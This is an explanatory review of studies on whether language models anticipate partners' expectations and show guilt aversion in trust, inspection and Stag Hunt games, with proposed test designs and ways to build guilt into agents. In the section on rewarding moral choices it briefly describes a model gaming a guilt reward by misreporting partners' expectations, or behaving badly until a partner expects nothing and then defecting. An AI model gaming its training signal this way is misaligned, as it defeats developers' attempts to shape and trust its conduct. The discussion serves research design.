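In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 2,099 language model agents and 251 people in two games that reward players for anticipating an opponent. In one, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when the employer doesn't. A computer program played the employer for 150 rounds.

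The simplest strategy in this game is to repeat whatever has worked before. A player with first-order beliefs tracks how often the employer inspects. A player with second-order beliefs also considers what the employer has come to expect. After several rounds of work, for example, the employer probably expects more work and will stop inspecting, so the employee can shirk. The researchers wrote a mathematical model of each strategy and checked which one best predicted each group's choices. They also prompted some agents to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

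| Player | Average payoff per round | Best-fitting approach |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | Second-order beliefs |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Second-order beliefs |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Repeating what paid off |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | Second-order beliefs |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Repeating what paid off |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | First-order beliefs |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | None of the three |
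| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | Second-order beliefs |

GPT-5 played about as well as people without a special prompt. In the other game, a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, it did better than people, and its scores rose against opponents that reasoned more deeply, while people's scores fell. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models can presumably do at least as well.

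The fits describe patterns in the language models' choices but are weaker evidence of how the language models made them. The second-order model described Gemini's play best, yet Gemini's explicit predictions of the employer's choice were worse than chance. Under the same model, GPT-5 would have changed its action in 43% of rounds, but it changed its action in 53%.

Both games are also competitive. An employee who realises that the employer expects work can use this belief to get away with shirking. A guilt-averse trustee has the same kind of belief and uses it in the opposite way, to avoid disappointing the trustor. A model that is good at the inspection game may therefore be able to form second-order beliefs without having any tendency to live up to them. (In a trust game, the experimenter can also state the trustor's expectation in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to infer it.)

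### From beliefs to choices

A model can hold accurate information about another player without acting on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and a game about finding a hidden impostor. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to read facts such as an opponent's strategy or secret card from the language model's internal activations, and they also asked the language model for the same facts in words. In four of the five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer.

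To test whether these internal beliefs affected choices, the researchers pushed the model toward a particular belief about its opponent. They did this by adding a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that can be added or subtracted to change its behaviour. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, steering moved the model's choices closer to what it would do if the belief were true, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to 50%. The probe may have identified a poor direction for steering, so these results don't show that the beliefs barely matter. But finding an expectation inside a model with a probe is not enough to show that the expectation influences its choices.

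Beliefs stated in the prompt had a much stronger effect on choices, but they did not reliably improve the models' payoffs. The order of the options also affected choices. A model often gave the action that best fitted its internal belief a probability above 90% when that action was listed first, but usually a much lower probability when it was listed second.

However, models do not always act on a belief stated in the prompt. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* asked three older open models how traits such as age affect the amount a trustor sends, then had the models play trustors with those traits. The table shows how closely the ranking of the amounts sent matched the model's beliefs or, in the last row, a slightly altered set of beliefs given in the prompt. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

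| What the prompt contained | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The model's own beliefs | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Slightly altered beliefs | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.08 |

These were beliefs about whole groups of people, and a model playing one character may fail to apply them. A statement about what a specific partner expects is easier to act on, and it resembles the statements about a specific opponent that Sobotka and colleagues found effective.

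The trust games in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* allow a more direct comparison of beliefs and choices, because GPT-4o gave both in the same reply. As trustee, it returned money 95% of the time but predicted that 64% of others would. People in an earlier experiment with the same games returned money 33% of the time and predicted that 28% of others would. Their predictions were close to their own behaviour, as false consensus would produce, while GPT-4o predicted that others would be much less cooperative than it was. Kumar and colleagues found a different mismatch in trustors, who sent very different amounts but predicted nearly the same returns.

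GPT-4o's belief about other trustees is a first-order belief, and the researchers did not ask what it thought the trustor expected. But their six sets of payoffs allow a rough check, because simple guilt implies a different minimum guilt sensitivity, θ, for each. As before, τ is the trustee's estimate of the probability the trustor assigns to the money being returned.

| Trustee's gain from keeping (points) | Trustor's loss (points) | Minimum θ for returning | People who returned | GPT-4o replies that returned |
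|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1/τ | 18% | 88% |
| 30 | 30 | 1/τ | 27% | 86% |
| 30 | 50 | 0.6/τ | 25% | 98% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.5/τ | 35% | 100% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.33/τ | 40% | 98% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.2/τ | 51% | 100% |

People returned money more often as the minimum θ fell. GPT-4o did too, but its rate rose only slightly. If GPT-4o assumed that trustors were as optimistic about trustees in these games as it was, then τ was about 0.6 in the first two rows, and GPT-4o would have needed a θ of at least 1.67 to return the money. A θ that high is possible, but a habit of cooperating whenever the partner has cooperated is a simpler explanation for the figures.

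The same paper reports that o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models, almost never cooperated in these games. Guilt is hard to observe in a model that almost always or almost never cooperates. If the model believes others expect more of it, that can hardly raise a cooperation rate already close to 100%, and it may not raise one close to zero if keeping the money is far more attractive. A good test therefore needs payoffs at which the model sometimes shares and sometimes doesn't.

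### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to vary a partner's disclosed expectation and measure how a language model's choice responds. None appears to estimate θ for a model either. Researchers have used induced-belief designs with people for almost twenty years, and running such an experiment with a model would require changing only one sentence in a prompt.

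Some recent experiments come close to testing this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), each agent sees a single number that measures how similar its partner is to it, but not the agents' earlier interactions. Seeing this number can induce cooperation. However, a model may reason that a similar partner will make the same choice, so cooperating is the best way to reach mutual cooperation. This reasoning doesn't require any concern about what the partner expects.

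*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt gives the model favourable beliefs about its opponent but also describes the cooperative strategy to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the strategy is to keep cooperating and to respond to exploitation with three rounds of retaliation and forgiveness. The paper therefore interprets success as evidence that a model can carry out a given plan when its beliefs are favourable. A model that cooperates under this prompt may be following the plan without using the beliefs.

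### Estimating preferences from choices

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose treating language models as economic agents and estimating their preferences before companies deploy them. An evaluator would have a model play standard games with many different payoffs, record its choices and beliefs, and fit several utility functions to the data. The candidates include guilt aversion, self-interest, inequity aversion and a Kantian preference for acting as one would want everyone to act. The fitted function should then predict the model's choices in games left out of the fitting.

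Their example comes from the GPT-4o experiment above, which the three of them ran with a fourth researcher. Chen and colleagues report a "guilt parameter" of 0.67 for GPT-4o (0.61 in the February 2026 version of the experiment), compared with 0.24 for people. But this parameter is Fehr and Schmidt's β, which measures the dislike of being ahead, not guilt aversion. To estimate θ from the same games, they would also need to know what GPT-4o thought the trustor expected.

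According to the paper reporting the experiment, these estimates also should not be read psychologically. GPT-4o's choices varied so little that many preferences could produce them, so the parameters only summarise what it did under the assumed formula.

Another difficulty is that a model may make poor choices for reasons unrelated to its preferences. A low contribution to a public good, for example, could reflect indifference to others, failure to consider later rounds or chance. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and such imperfections together. They assume that a model values an outcome as follows:

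value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × gap between the payoffs + e × environmental benefit

The letters are weights that the researchers estimate from the model's choices. Five further parameters describe how consistently the model picks the more valuable action, how much it discounts the future, how often it considers only the current round, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. The method searches for combinations of weights and parameters that make the observed choices likely, and it reports how uncertain each estimate is.

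Abels and colleagues applied this to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources and risks. They also gave the models 15 preference tests, ten established and five new, in which a model chooses between fixed outcomes. All three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in these tests, but the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in the games.

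A model may say that it would repay a disappointed partner and then keep the money when it has to choose. Researchers should therefore estimate a model's guilt sensitivity, θ, from its choices in the game itself rather than from a hypothetical questionnaire like the one Attanasi and colleagues gave to trustees.

The method detected preferences that the researchers had put into the prompt. The average estimate of a in the games was 0.05 for models told to care only about themselves and 0.93 for models told to care only about others. A researcher could check an estimate of θ in the same way, by telling some agents to avoid disappointing their partners and others to ignore their partners' expectations. If the estimates did not differ between the two groups, the method would probably be failing to detect guilt.

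The formula above has no term for what the partner expects, and the partner is a program whose rule is in the prompt. But the method can use other formulas, so a researcher could subtract θ times the amount by which the partner's payoff falls short of what it expected. The games would then need a partner whose stated expectation varies between cases.

### How to run the test

The simplest test uses the trust game from earlier, with the model as trustee choosing between sharing ($10 each) and keeping ($14 for itself and nothing for the trustor). The researcher tells the model that the trustor has chosen to trust it, and how likely she thought it was to share before the game began. The researcher draws this probability at random. Each conversation includes only one probability, because seeing several could suggest to the model that its answers should differ. Half of the prompts list sharing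 first and half list keeping first.

If a higher expectation makes the model more likely to share, possible reasons include guilt aversion and compliance, the tendency to do whatever the prompt seems to ask for. Reciprocity again predicts less sharing, and inequity aversion predicts no change. An average across many prompts could hide opposite responses, as it did for the dictators in Khalmetski and colleagues' study, so the researcher should also estimate the effect separately for each wording.

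A trustor who thinks there is only a 25% chance of sharing expects $2.50 from going in, but she could have had $5 by staying out, so the model may conclude that she was being generous or that she doesn't understand the game. In a second version, a coin toss could decide whether she goes in. The model then couldn't infer her kindness from her expectation, so any difference between the two versions would help show how much reciprocity matters.

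Several other explanations could produce a rising response, and each needs its own control.

The model may be anchoring on the number, meaning that it is more likely to share simply because a large number appears next to the word "share". To test this, the researcher can reword some prompts to report the chance the trustor gave to keeping, so that a 75% chance of sharing becomes a 25% chance of keeping. A guilt-averse model should respond to both descriptions the same way. The researcher can also add an irrelevant number, such as the percentage of participants who are left-handed, and check that it has no effect. Anchoring is a more serious problem in games where the trustee chooses an amount, because the model can copy the number directly.

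A model trained to be helpful may treat "she expects you to share" as an implied request. The prompt should therefore explain that the trustor did not know anyone would see her guess and that she was paid for accuracy. Better still, the researcher can vary what the trustor wants separately from what she expects. One trustor might ask the model to share but think there is a 25% chance that it will, and another might make no request but put the chance at 75%. Guilt aversion predicts more sharing with the second trustor, while a model that mainly follows requests should share more with the first.

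The model may recognise Charness and Dufwenberg's published experiment and give the answer it associates with the theory. New stories and payoffs make this less likely. Chen and colleagues worry that companies could train models to play well-known games fairly, so they also suggest drawing payoffs and descriptions from a very large set. They add that playing fairly regardless of the payoffs would reveal this training. New payoffs are especially useful for testing guilt aversion because the theory predicts how much the response should change.

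A model may treat the trustor's expectation as evidence of a norm. If the trustor expects sharing, the model may infer that most trustees share and do the same. A researcher can test this by disclosing both the trustor's expectation and how many other trustees shared, and varying the two independently, as Danilov and colleagues did in experiments with people. The model may also take the expectation as a sign of what is morally appropriate. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) found that people considered an equal split the most appropriate gift in a dictator game, whether or not a language model was involved. A researcher could ask the model in separate conversations to rate how appropriate keeping and sharing are, then check whether its ratings change with the disclosed expectation.

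It would also help to ask the model, in another conversation with the same prompt, what it thinks the trustor expects. If its answer does not follow the disclosed number, the model may have misread the prompt or disbelieved the number. In that case, finding that its cooperation does not change with the number would provide little evidence about guilt.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example of estimating θ, suppose a model shares in 30% of conversations when the trustor's disclosed expectation is 25%, and in 80% when it is 75%. If the model believes the prompt, τ is 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

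Under simple guilt, sharing is worth $10 to the model, and keeping is worth 14 − 10θτ. The advantage of sharing is therefore 10θτ − 4. A purely consistent player would share whenever this is positive. A logit model allows for inconsistent choices by adding noise, as in Cook and colleagues' estimates for dictators:

ln(probability of sharing ÷ probability of keeping) = (10θτ − 4) / λ

The left-hand side is called the log-odds of sharing, and λ is again the amount of noise.

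When the model shares 30% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.847. When it shares 80% of the time, they are ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.386. This gives two equations:

(2.5θ − 4) / λ = −0.847

(7.5θ − 4) / λ = 1.386

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 5θ/λ = 2.234, so θ/λ is about 0.447. Putting this into the first equation gives 1.117 − 4/λ = −0.847, so λ is about 2.04. Multiplying the two results gives θ as about 0.91.

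The model should be equally likely to share or keep when 10θτ equals 4. This happens when τ is 0.4/0.91, or about 0.44, which is the model's switching belief. If the trustor thinks the chance of sharing is above 44%, the model shares more often than not.

With 100 conversations at each expectation, the 95% confidence interval for θ would run from about 0.76 to 1.06. But the formula has two unknowns, so it can fit any two observations exactly, and testing it requires a third expectation. At an expectation of 50%, the formula predicts that the model shares about 57% of the time.

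Even a good fit would not prove that guilt produced the response. A model that simply becomes more compliant as the stated number rises could share at the same rates, which would give the same θ of 0.91.

The estimate also assumes that the model has no other reason to share. Suppose it also values sharing itself at $2, whatever the trustor expects. The advantage of sharing is then 10θτ − 2, and the same data give a θ of only about 0.45 and a λ of 1.02. The switching belief is still 0.44 because it describes the observed behaviour, while the estimate of θ also depends on which other motives the researcher includes.

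Changing the payoffs can help with both problems. The table shows how often the model would share under different explanations of the invented data. In the second and third rows, the trustor receives $20 if the model shares, as in the higher-stakes version of Stringhi's experiment in *Guilt and Fairness*. In the last two rows, the model gets $16 if it keeps the money.

| Payoffs and explanation | Shares when the trustor expects 25% | Shares when the trustor expects 75% |
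|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 30% | 80% |
| Trustor gets $20 from sharing; simple guilt | 57% | 99% |
| Trustor gets $20 from sharing; compliance with the number | 30% | 80% |
| Model gets $16 from keeping; θ of 0.91 and no other motive | 14% | 60% |
| Model gets $16 from keeping; θ of 0.45 and a $2 taste for sharing | 6% | 36% |

Under simple guilt, doubling what the trustor stands to lose doubles the effect of her expectation, but it doesn't affect a model that only follows the number. An altruistic model would also share more when the trustor gains more from it, whether her expectation is low or high. A model that dislikes having less than the trustor strongly enough would share less, because sharing now leaves it with $10 less than her. Raising the reward for keeping helps distinguish guilt from a general preference for sharing, if that preference doesn't depend on the reward.

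A researcher could fit θ on some payoffs and wordings, then use it to predict choices on others. Inequity aversion, reciprocity and compliance should be fitted and tested in the same way, with the same allowance for noise. If simple guilt predicts the new choices best, θ describes something fairly stable about how the model responds to expectations. If θ has to change with every new story, as the patterns in Dong and colleagues' experiments often did, it describes little more than the model's response to a particular prompt.

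## Can a guilt term be built into an agent?

If no existing model is guilt averse, a developer could still try to build one that is. One way is to subtract a penalty for guilt from the reward the agent learns from. Computer scientists call this reward shaping.

### Hunters that learn from guilt

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) appears to describe the only full version of simple guilt built into a learning agent. Its agents are small programs that use no language. They play the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. In one version, each gets 40 points if both hunt the stag and 20 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

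It is an equilibrium for both hunters to go for the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. A hunter that cares only about points should go for the stag only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Selfish learning agents therefore often settle for hares, although they would earn twice as much by hunting the stag together.

Each of Nguyen and colleagues' agents keeps a first-order belief (how likely the partner is to hunt the stag) and a second-order belief (how likely the partner thinks the agent is to do so). The paper numbers each of these one lower. After every round, the agent learns what both hunters did and goes through the following steps:

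1. It predicts what the partner would have done if the partner cared only about points. With these payoffs, it predicts the stag only if its second-order belief is above two thirds.
2. It checks this prediction against what the partner did. A correct prediction raises its confidence in this way of reasoning, and a wrong one lowers it.
3. It moves its first-order belief toward the prediction and its second-order belief toward what it has just done itself. The more confident it is, the further both beliefs move.
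4. It uses the two beliefs to work out how many points the partner expected, then subtracts θ times the partner's shortfall from its own points.
5. It uses the result to update its estimate of how good its choice was.

If both beliefs are at 50%, the partner is equally likely to get 40, 30, 20 or 0 points, so the agent thinks the partner expects 22.5. If the agent then hunts a hare while the partner hunts the stag, the partner gets nothing. With a guilt sensitivity (θ) of 1, guilt over this 22.5-point shortfall would lower the agent's reward from 30 to 7.5.

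The order of the steps differs from the 2007 theory, which measures the shortfall from what the partner expected before play began. These agents update their beliefs before measuring the shortfall, so the expectation already partly reflects the outcome. Suppose both hunters go for hares, and the agent's confidence is now 0.6. Both of its beliefs drop from 50% to 20%, and the points it thinks the partner expected drop from 22.5 to 19.2. Since the partner got 20, the agent feels no guilt, although the original formula would count a shortfall of 2.5.

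### How guilt gets the hunters away from the hares

Suppose the partner is hunting hares. The agent gets 20 points if it also hunts hares and nothing if it hunts the stag, but hunting the stag leaves the partner with 30 points instead of 20. If the agent thinks the partner expects 30, hunting hares leaves the partner 10 points short. The agent then prefers the stag if 10θ exceeds the 20 points it gives up, which requires θ to be greater than 2. If the agent thinks the partner expects 22, the shortfall is only 2 points, and θ must be greater than 10.

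Nguyen and colleagues prove that when θ is above this threshold, both hunting the stag is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. This seems to contradict Battigalli and Dufwenberg's Observation 2, under which the hare equilibrium survives any amount of guilt because both hunters expect the 20 points they get. Nguyen and colleagues instead assume in their proof that the hunters expect more than 20 points even when both hunt hares, which means the hunters' expectations are wrong.

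A learning agent can be wrong for a while, and guilt may push it toward the stag during that time. If both hunters keep hunting hares, the expectation falls to 20 and the bad equilibrium returns. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that agents that start with an expectation of 20 or less must first raise it. When the two beliefs are equal, this requires both to be above one third.

Yet their agents also learned to cooperate from pessimistic starting points, probably because the researchers set θ at 200 in this experiment. With θ that high, even if the agent believes its partner expects only 20 points, guilt reduces the agent's payoff by 4,000 points when it hunts a hare while the partner hunts the stag. The agent therefore prefers the stag if it thinks the chance that its partner will hunt the stag is above 0.5%. The hare equilibrium still exists, but learning agents try actions at random,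 and a single stag hunt by the partner is enough to make hunting hares look very bad.

Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval estimated an average θ of 0.31 in people. At that level, the agent would still need to see a chance of about 55%, compared with 67% without guilt. The experiment therefore shows the effect of very strong guilt, and guilt at the human level might help much less.

The comparison group in this experiment also had a guilt term, but its agents never updated their second-order beliefs. After 500 steps, the agents that did update them cooperated more, especially when both hunters started out unlikely to cooperate. This is evidence that keeping track of what a partner expects helps cooperation, but it is little evidence about the effect of guilt itself.

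A second experiment did include agents without guilt. Two hunters moved around a grid of 16 squares, where they could catch a moving stag together or a hare alone. Selfish learners failed to cooperate wherever they started. When the hunters started near the stag, inequity-averse agents learned to cooperate about as well as guilt-averse ones. When the hunters started near the hares, guilt-averse agents learned faster than inequity-averse ones, and those that updated their second-order beliefs learned fastest. Inequity aversion may have helped less because two hunters who both catch hares already get equal rewards.

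Nguyen and colleagues also added their guilt term to an existing learning method in a game where two or four agents can attack a beast together or collect small treasures alone. The agents learned to attack the beast sooner. But all these games are variations on the Stag Hunt, in which an agent that cooperates with a cooperative partner gives up nothing. In a trust game, guilt would have to outweigh what the trustee gains by keeping the money.

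### Taking the size of guilt from people

A developer has to choose a value for θ. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to estimate it from human data. They used an earlier brain-imaging experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for both themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah found that after a partner's bad outcome, participants were 1.118 points less happy on a 100-point scale when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had made it.

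They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. An agent that gambled was penalized by 1.118 times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell below the gamble's average. These agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human figure of 48.4%. Agents trained with a penalty weight of 1 instead of 1.118 chose it 39.8% of the time, and agents with no penalty chose it 10.1% of the time.

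The close match is probably luck. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with any weight from about −13 to 16. The units also differ. The estimate measures points of happiness per bad outcome, while the agents lose points of reward per point of shortfall. Mehta and Shah also trained each kind of agent only once, so some of the difference between the agents with weights of 1 and 1.118 may be chance.

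The penalty is closer to a dislike of gambling with someone else's money than to guilt aversion, because it treats the gamble's average payoff as the partner's expectation, whatever the partner believes.

### Fine-tuning a language model on a utility function

A language model usually makes choices without a reward that a developer could add a guilt term to. One way to change its preferences is fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* did this with GPT-4o by writing down a utility function, calculating the best choice under it in hundreds of games, and training the model on those choices.

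They used two utility functions. A selfish player maximises its own expected points. A Kantian player also asks what would happen if the other player behaved as it does:

value = ½ × (points expected given how others usually play) + ½ × (points expected if the other player used the same strategy)

The training game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 75 points, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 10. A Kantian player who plans to exploit a cooperative first mover imagines meeting a copy of itself. It would get 90 points half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 50. Since mutual cooperation gives 75, the player has a moral reason to cooperate.

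Each utility function had 400 training examples with different payoffs, and each example contained the reasoning as well as the answer. In about 80% of them, the right answer differed from what other types of player, such as altruists, would choose. The researchers then tested the models on the games they had used to study GPT-4o, including trust games, which were not in the training data.

| How often the player cooperated | People | GPT-4o | Selfish training | Kantian training |
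|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover in the prisoner's dilemma | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Second mover, after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Second mover, after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trustor sends money | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trustee returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

The Kantian model seems to have learned more than a habit of cooperating. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, less than the average of 50 when one player exploited the other. This removes the Kantian reason to return cooperation, and the model returned it only 32% of the time, compared with every time in the other five versions.

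The results for the selfish model are less encouraging, because it returned money 55% of the time when a selfish trustee should never do so. It also returned money more often when keeping it was worth 90 points (77% of cases) than when keeping it was worth 80 (33%). Training had stopped the model from cooperating as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma but had not given it a consistent preference in the trust game.

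Some effects of the training reached well beyond these games. In a simulated market with two sellers, when the prompts stressed competition, the selfish model set prices at the level economists would predict for self-interested sellers. The Kantian model set them lower, and the original GPT-4o set them higher.

### What training for guilt would need

The researchers gave every training example the same first-order beliefs, taken from how often people cooperate. This would not work for guilt aversion, because the model has to learn to change its choice according to what its partner expects. The examples would need to include a second-order belief and vary it while the payoffs stay the same.

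In one of their trust games, the trustee can return money, so that both players get 60 points, or keep it, so that the trustee gets 90 and the trustor 10. If the trustor puts the chance of a return at τ, keeping the money leaves her 50τ points short of what she expected. For a trustee with a θ of 1, keeping is worth 90 − 50τ and returning is worth 60, so the trustee should return the money if τ is above 60%. One training example could give these payoffs and a τ of 80%, with "return" as the correct answer, and another could give the same payoffs and a τ of 40%, with "keep" as the answer.

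The wording and payoffs should also vary, as in a test of an existing model, so that the model can't simply learn that a large percentage means "return". The test after training should include cases without a percentage, in which the model has to infer the trustor's expectation from a promise or from what the trustor gave up.

This training would make GPT-4o less generous in some situations. It already returns money in almost every trust game, so it would mostly have to learn to keep the money when nobody expects it back. A developer who only wants more cooperation would have little reason to train it this way.

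### Rewarding moral choices

Reinforcement learning trains a model without supplying correct answers. The model tries out choices, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used this method to train a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. Another was the two players' combined points. The training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

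The penalty for defecting against a cooperator resembles guilt, because someone who has just cooperated probably expects cooperation in return. But the penalty depends on what the partner did, not on what the partner expects. If a partner cooperated last time but now expects defection, this reward still penalises the model for defecting, while a guilt term would not. If a partner defected last time but is now relying on the model's promise to cooperate, only the guilt term would penalise the model for defecting.

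To turn this into a guilt reward, the developer needs a number for the partner's expectation. Asking the model for this number would be risky, because it could learn to avoid the penalty by reporting that nobody expects anything of it. Nguyen and colleagues' agents also calculate guilt from their own beliefs, but a fixed rule updates those beliefs, so the agents can't choose them. For a language model, the training program could draw the expectation at random, state it in the prompt and use the same number to calculate the reward.

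Using a real partner's expectation would be more realistic, but it would give the model another way to avoid guilt. In a long game, the model could behave badly until its partner expected nothing from it, then defect without guilt. Changing partners often would help, provided that new partners know nothing about the model's past.

It is unclear whether a preference learned in games extends to other situations. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues' training and test games were too similar to show that it does. It also objects that both they and the researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o focused on the model's answers and paid little attention to its reasoning. The reasoning matters for guilt because two models can make the same choice even if only one has considered what its partner expects.

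*Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model only on numerical games, without any moral language, reduced its harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction occurred only when the model trained on repeated public-goods games, not on two-player games about reciprocity, and only when the difficulty suited the model. If guilt training works similarly, the two-player trust game that economists prefer for measuring guilt may be a poor choice for teaching it.

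### Steering a model from the inside

A developer can also change a model's behaviour while it runs, without further training. In a study of altruism, Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model two dictator-game prompts that differed in a single word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as an equal split.

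The researchers looked for features whose activity differed between the generous and selfish prompts in the same direction across nine pairs of wordings. They kept 2,048 of these and used 655 to build the vector, weighting each by the difference in its activity. They then added the vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model responded to a neutral prompt.

As the trustor, the model invested 16.4% of its money without the vector, 43.2% with the vector added, and 2.8% with it subtracted. The vector also changed how generous the model was in public-goods games, although the researchers had built it from the dictator game alone. It had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not simply raising or lowering every number the model gave.

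Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of the features they could link to emotion were negative, with words such as "hate" and "sad". They suggest that the model's giving may have more to do with avoiding bad feelings such as guilt than with pursuing good ones. Their interventions offer little support for this, because changing the emotional features hardly affected how much the model gave, while changing features related to strategy, such as self-interest and fairness, had a large effect.

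The altruism vector pushes the model toward generosity, whatever the recipient expects. A guilt vector should make the model's choice depend more on that expectation. A researcher could build one from prompts that describe the model either as hating to let people down or as not minding it. To test it, the researcher should have the model play the trustee or the dictator, and apply the vector both when the recipient expects a lot and when the recipient expects nothing. An altruism vector should increase giving in both cases, and a guilt vector only in the first.

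### Telling a model to feel guilty

The easiest method is to put guilt in the prompt. There is some precedent with people. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) cites an experiment by Ketelaar and Au (2003) in which inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Instructions about character have uneven effects on models. In Zhang and colleagues' dictator game, Llama gave 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. GPT-4o stayed highly cooperative whether it was told that it was self-interested or that it balanced self-interest with Kantian morality. But the newer models that Abels and colleagues tested responded strongly when told to care only about themselves or only about others. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025)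 put morality into the situation rather than the model's character, by giving games such as the prisoner's dilemma a realistic moral setting. No model behaved morally in all of the games.

"You feel guilty about what you did to your partner" and "you dislike letting people down" are also different instructions. The first describes a feeling about the past and may lead the model to make amends, or just to write the way guilty people write. The second describes the preference in the economists' theory. Either could make a model more generous to everyone, so the researcher would again have to vary what the partner expects.

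A more exact prompt could give the model the formula and a value of θ and tell it to calculate the result. A capable model could presumably do this, but it would be applying a rule written for one kind of situation. That may be enough for a narrow task where the partner's expectation is known, such as meeting a promised delivery date.

### Would guilt-prone agents survive among others?

Users and developers are likely to copy agents that do well and abandon those that do badly. Evolutionary game theory models this kind of process by assuming that successful strategies spread through a population, and it can show when guilt-prone agents would last.

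Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han simulate populations that play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In their model, guilt lowers an agent's payoff after it defects. This is simpler than guilt aversion because it doesn't depend on what the partner expected. Guilt-prone agents defect in the first round, and some then switch to cooperation. An agent with non-social guilt switches regardless of its partner. An agent with social guilt feels guilty only if its partner does too, and finding this out lowers its payoff further.

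When everyone plays with everyone else, non-social guilt dies out, because agents that never feel guilty exploit it. Social guilt can survive if it is the right size. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. If the cost of guilt is below about 1, agents that feel guilty but carry on defecting do better than those that change their ways. The upper limit comes from competition with defectors who feel no guilt. Social guilt has the advantage over them if:

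cost of guilt + 11 × cost of finding out whether the partner feels guilty < 9

If an agent loses 0.5 points by finding out, it can therefore lose at most 3.5 to guilt. Even then, agents with non-social guilt can replace those with social guilt because they don't lose points by finding out. Guiltless defectors then exploit the agents with non-social guilt, and social guilt can spread again among the defectors.

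Guilt does better when agents interact only with their neighbours. On a grid and in networks where a few agents have many connections, guilt-prone agents form clusters and mostly meet each other, so social guilt survives over a much wider range of costs. When cooperation gives the partner 4 points instead of 2, even non-social guilt becomes common in the networks with highly connected agents. A developer who releases guilt-prone agents may therefore need to consider whom the agents will meet as well as how strong their guilt should be.

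Guilt can also survive by repairing relationships. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) describes models of this, developed partly with Sarita Rosenstock. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma sometimes defect by mistake, and two players who return defection for defection can get stuck punishing each other. An apology can end this, but only if players can't profit by apologising and then defecting again.

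A costly apology solves the problem because restoring cooperation is worth more to a player who intends to cooperate. Suppose each player gets 2 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 3. With ten rounds left, a sincere player gains 10 points by restoring cooperation. A player who plans to defect straight away gains only 2 points before the partner stops cooperating again. Giving up between 2 and 10 points to apologize is therefore worthwhile only for the sincere player.

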